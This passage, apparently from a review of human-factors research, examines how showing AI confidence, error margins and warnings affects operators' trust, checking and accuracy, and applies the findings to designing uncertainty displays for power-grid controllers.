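A second experiment with 126 new people added a warning that the AI was overconfident or underconfident and feedback on ten practice tasks. About three-quarters of them now recognised the miscalibration, but their accuracy gains hardly changed. They lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence, although the answers were as good as before.

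The table gives the two error rates before and after each change to the display. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. Li and colleagues measured errors differently from the other two teams, so Li's rates are comparable only with each other.

| Change to the display | Accepting wrong advice | Rejecting right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence label added (Tatasciore and colleagues) | 27% → 28% | 12% → 11% |
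| Explanation added (Tatasciore and colleagues) | 28% → 27% | 14% → 9%* |
| Confidence score added (Pharmer and colleagues) | 51% → 61% | 26% → 24% |
| Overconfident instead of calibrated (Li and colleagues) | 28% → 41%* | 73% → 73% |
| Underconfident instead of calibrated (Li and colleagues) | 28% → 30% | 73% → 83%* |
| Warning and feedback added to overconfident AI (Li and colleagues) | 41% → 32%* | 73% → 80%* |

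Overconfidence only made people accept wrong advice more often, and underconfidence only made them reject right advice more often. A margin that is too narrow is equivalent to overconfidence, so it makes operators more likely to accept wrong advice, which is the more serious error. The warning reduced one error but increased the other. A company that discovers its margins are too narrow should therefore recalibrate or withdraw them, because telling operators to be careful would not restore the benefit of a correct number.

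### More detail and less checking

Engineers could also display uncertainty in finer detail, for example with a separate margin for every line. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested a similar choice with chatbot answers to difficult medical questions. They divided 192 people without medical jobs into four groups. The first saw no uncertainty, the second a single score for the whole answer, the third a score for each step of the reasoning, and the fourth each word shaded by its uncertainty. Each person answered eight questions, and the chatbot was wrong on four. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding.

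Word-by-word shading raised agreement with the chatbot from 67% to 73%, and the rise did not appear to be limited to its correct answers. People who saw a score for each step checked less. They opened links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for those who saw no uncertainty. Accuracy was 62–66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step display may have let people judge reliability without looking elsewhere. Relying on the display would be worse than checking if the scores were wrong, and the researchers note that chatbots' scores are often overconfident. In a control room, a detailed display of margins could likewise discourage operators from running the simulator.

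*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) used a setting closer to a real control room, in which 47 people ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three equipment failures. One group had on-screen procedures. The other also had an AI that diagnosed the fault and suggested what to do, including exact control settings from a reinforcement-learning controller. These participants saw an exact setting only if it fell inside an interval calculated by a second model, which experts had built from the plant's physics. Otherwise they saw the procedure and the interval. The system therefore used uncertainty to decide what to display, but did not show a confidence score.

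The group with the AI reacted faster, had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. This group recovered the plant about as well as the other group but scored lower on overall performance. Abbas and colleagues state in their summary that the AI increased situational awareness, or people's understanding of what was going on, but their comparison of the groups shows lower awareness with the AI. Eye tracking showed that people with the AI looked mainly at its suggestions and less at the procedures. When many alarms arrived at once, which is when an operator would most want help, they had trouble recovering the plant and following the suggestions closely.

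### How far the evidence reaches

The three vehicle and ship experiments used 259 students, and the photograph and medical studies used 444 people recruited online. The two icing studies described so far used 57 pilots. None showed a grid operator a margin on a line's loading. Professionals may read a margin more critically than students, or check less because they are busier.

The aids in these experiments were also wrong on between an eighth and a half of the decisions, far more often than a useful grid controller would be. If 1% of proposals are bad, an operator who examines 14 randomly chosen ones a day will see a bad one about once a week. How people treat a confidence signal when errors are that rare is an open question, and they could plausibly stop looking at it.

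Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed 15 grid operators in the Nordic countries for *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*. The operators considered automation essential for an increasingly volatile power system, but they worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Some were hesitant because of past experience with too many tools and outdated systems. Fifteen questionnaires can't show how operators would use a margin, but the operators' experience with too many tools is a reason to add it to a display they already watch instead of opening another window.

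### What to put on the display

The range should appear on the same scale as the physical limit. The best support comes from *Piloted Simulation to Evaluate the Utility of a Real Time Envelope Protection*, in which 29 pilots flew identical approaches with a simulated icing failure. The group with live cues showing how close the aircraft was to its safe flying limits had fewer potentially hazardous upsets, with no measurable increase in workload. The study tested limits without error margins, so it supports only part of the design. For the switching proposal, the display would mark the prediction at 88%, the limit at 100% and the 99.5% upper bound at 101%, so the operator can see that the bound exceeds the limit.

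The display should also explain what the number covers. Most of Li and colleagues' participants took a misleading percentage at face value, and Pharmer and colleagues' students did better when they knew what the aid took into account. A label such as "In 199 of 200 switches under similar conditions, the highest line loading stays below 101%" would be clearer than "Confidence 99.5%." Training can teach operators what the calibration leaves out, such as a transformer that the company replaced last week.

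Displays should mark unfamiliar conditions separately from the confidence percentage. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) recommends a similar flag when operators cannot get training in reading uncertainty, but did not test it on people. The icing and vehicle experiments give a reason to separate unfamiliar conditions from ordinary doubt. Suppose one "low confidence" label covered equal numbers of ordinary doubtful proposals, right 60% of the time, and unfamiliar ones, right 25% of the time. Proposals with that label would be right 42.5% of the time overall, which describes neither group. The hydrogen paper also advises operators to trigger a safety barrier when uncertainty is high. That works where shutting down is always safe, but on a congested grid the fallback can leave lines overloaded.

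There is weaker evidence for showing operators feedback on past accuracy. The display could include a line such as "94 of the last 100 loadings fell inside the 95% range", with a separate count for storms. In Li and colleagues' second experiment, feedback and a warning together helped people notice miscalibration but did not improve their decisions. The count therefore belongs mainly in the company's own monitoring.

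Operators should also practise on cases where the controller is wrong, especially those where the margin looks normal, as in the invented heatwave. None of these experiments compared training with and without failures, so this advice is based on how badly pilots did when the icing aid misled them. Such training could also teach operators to reject good proposals, for example if a third of the proposals in a simulator session fail. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate imperfect aids, perhaps because they expect perfection and overreact to mistakes. Trainers should therefore tell operators how often the controller fails in real use.
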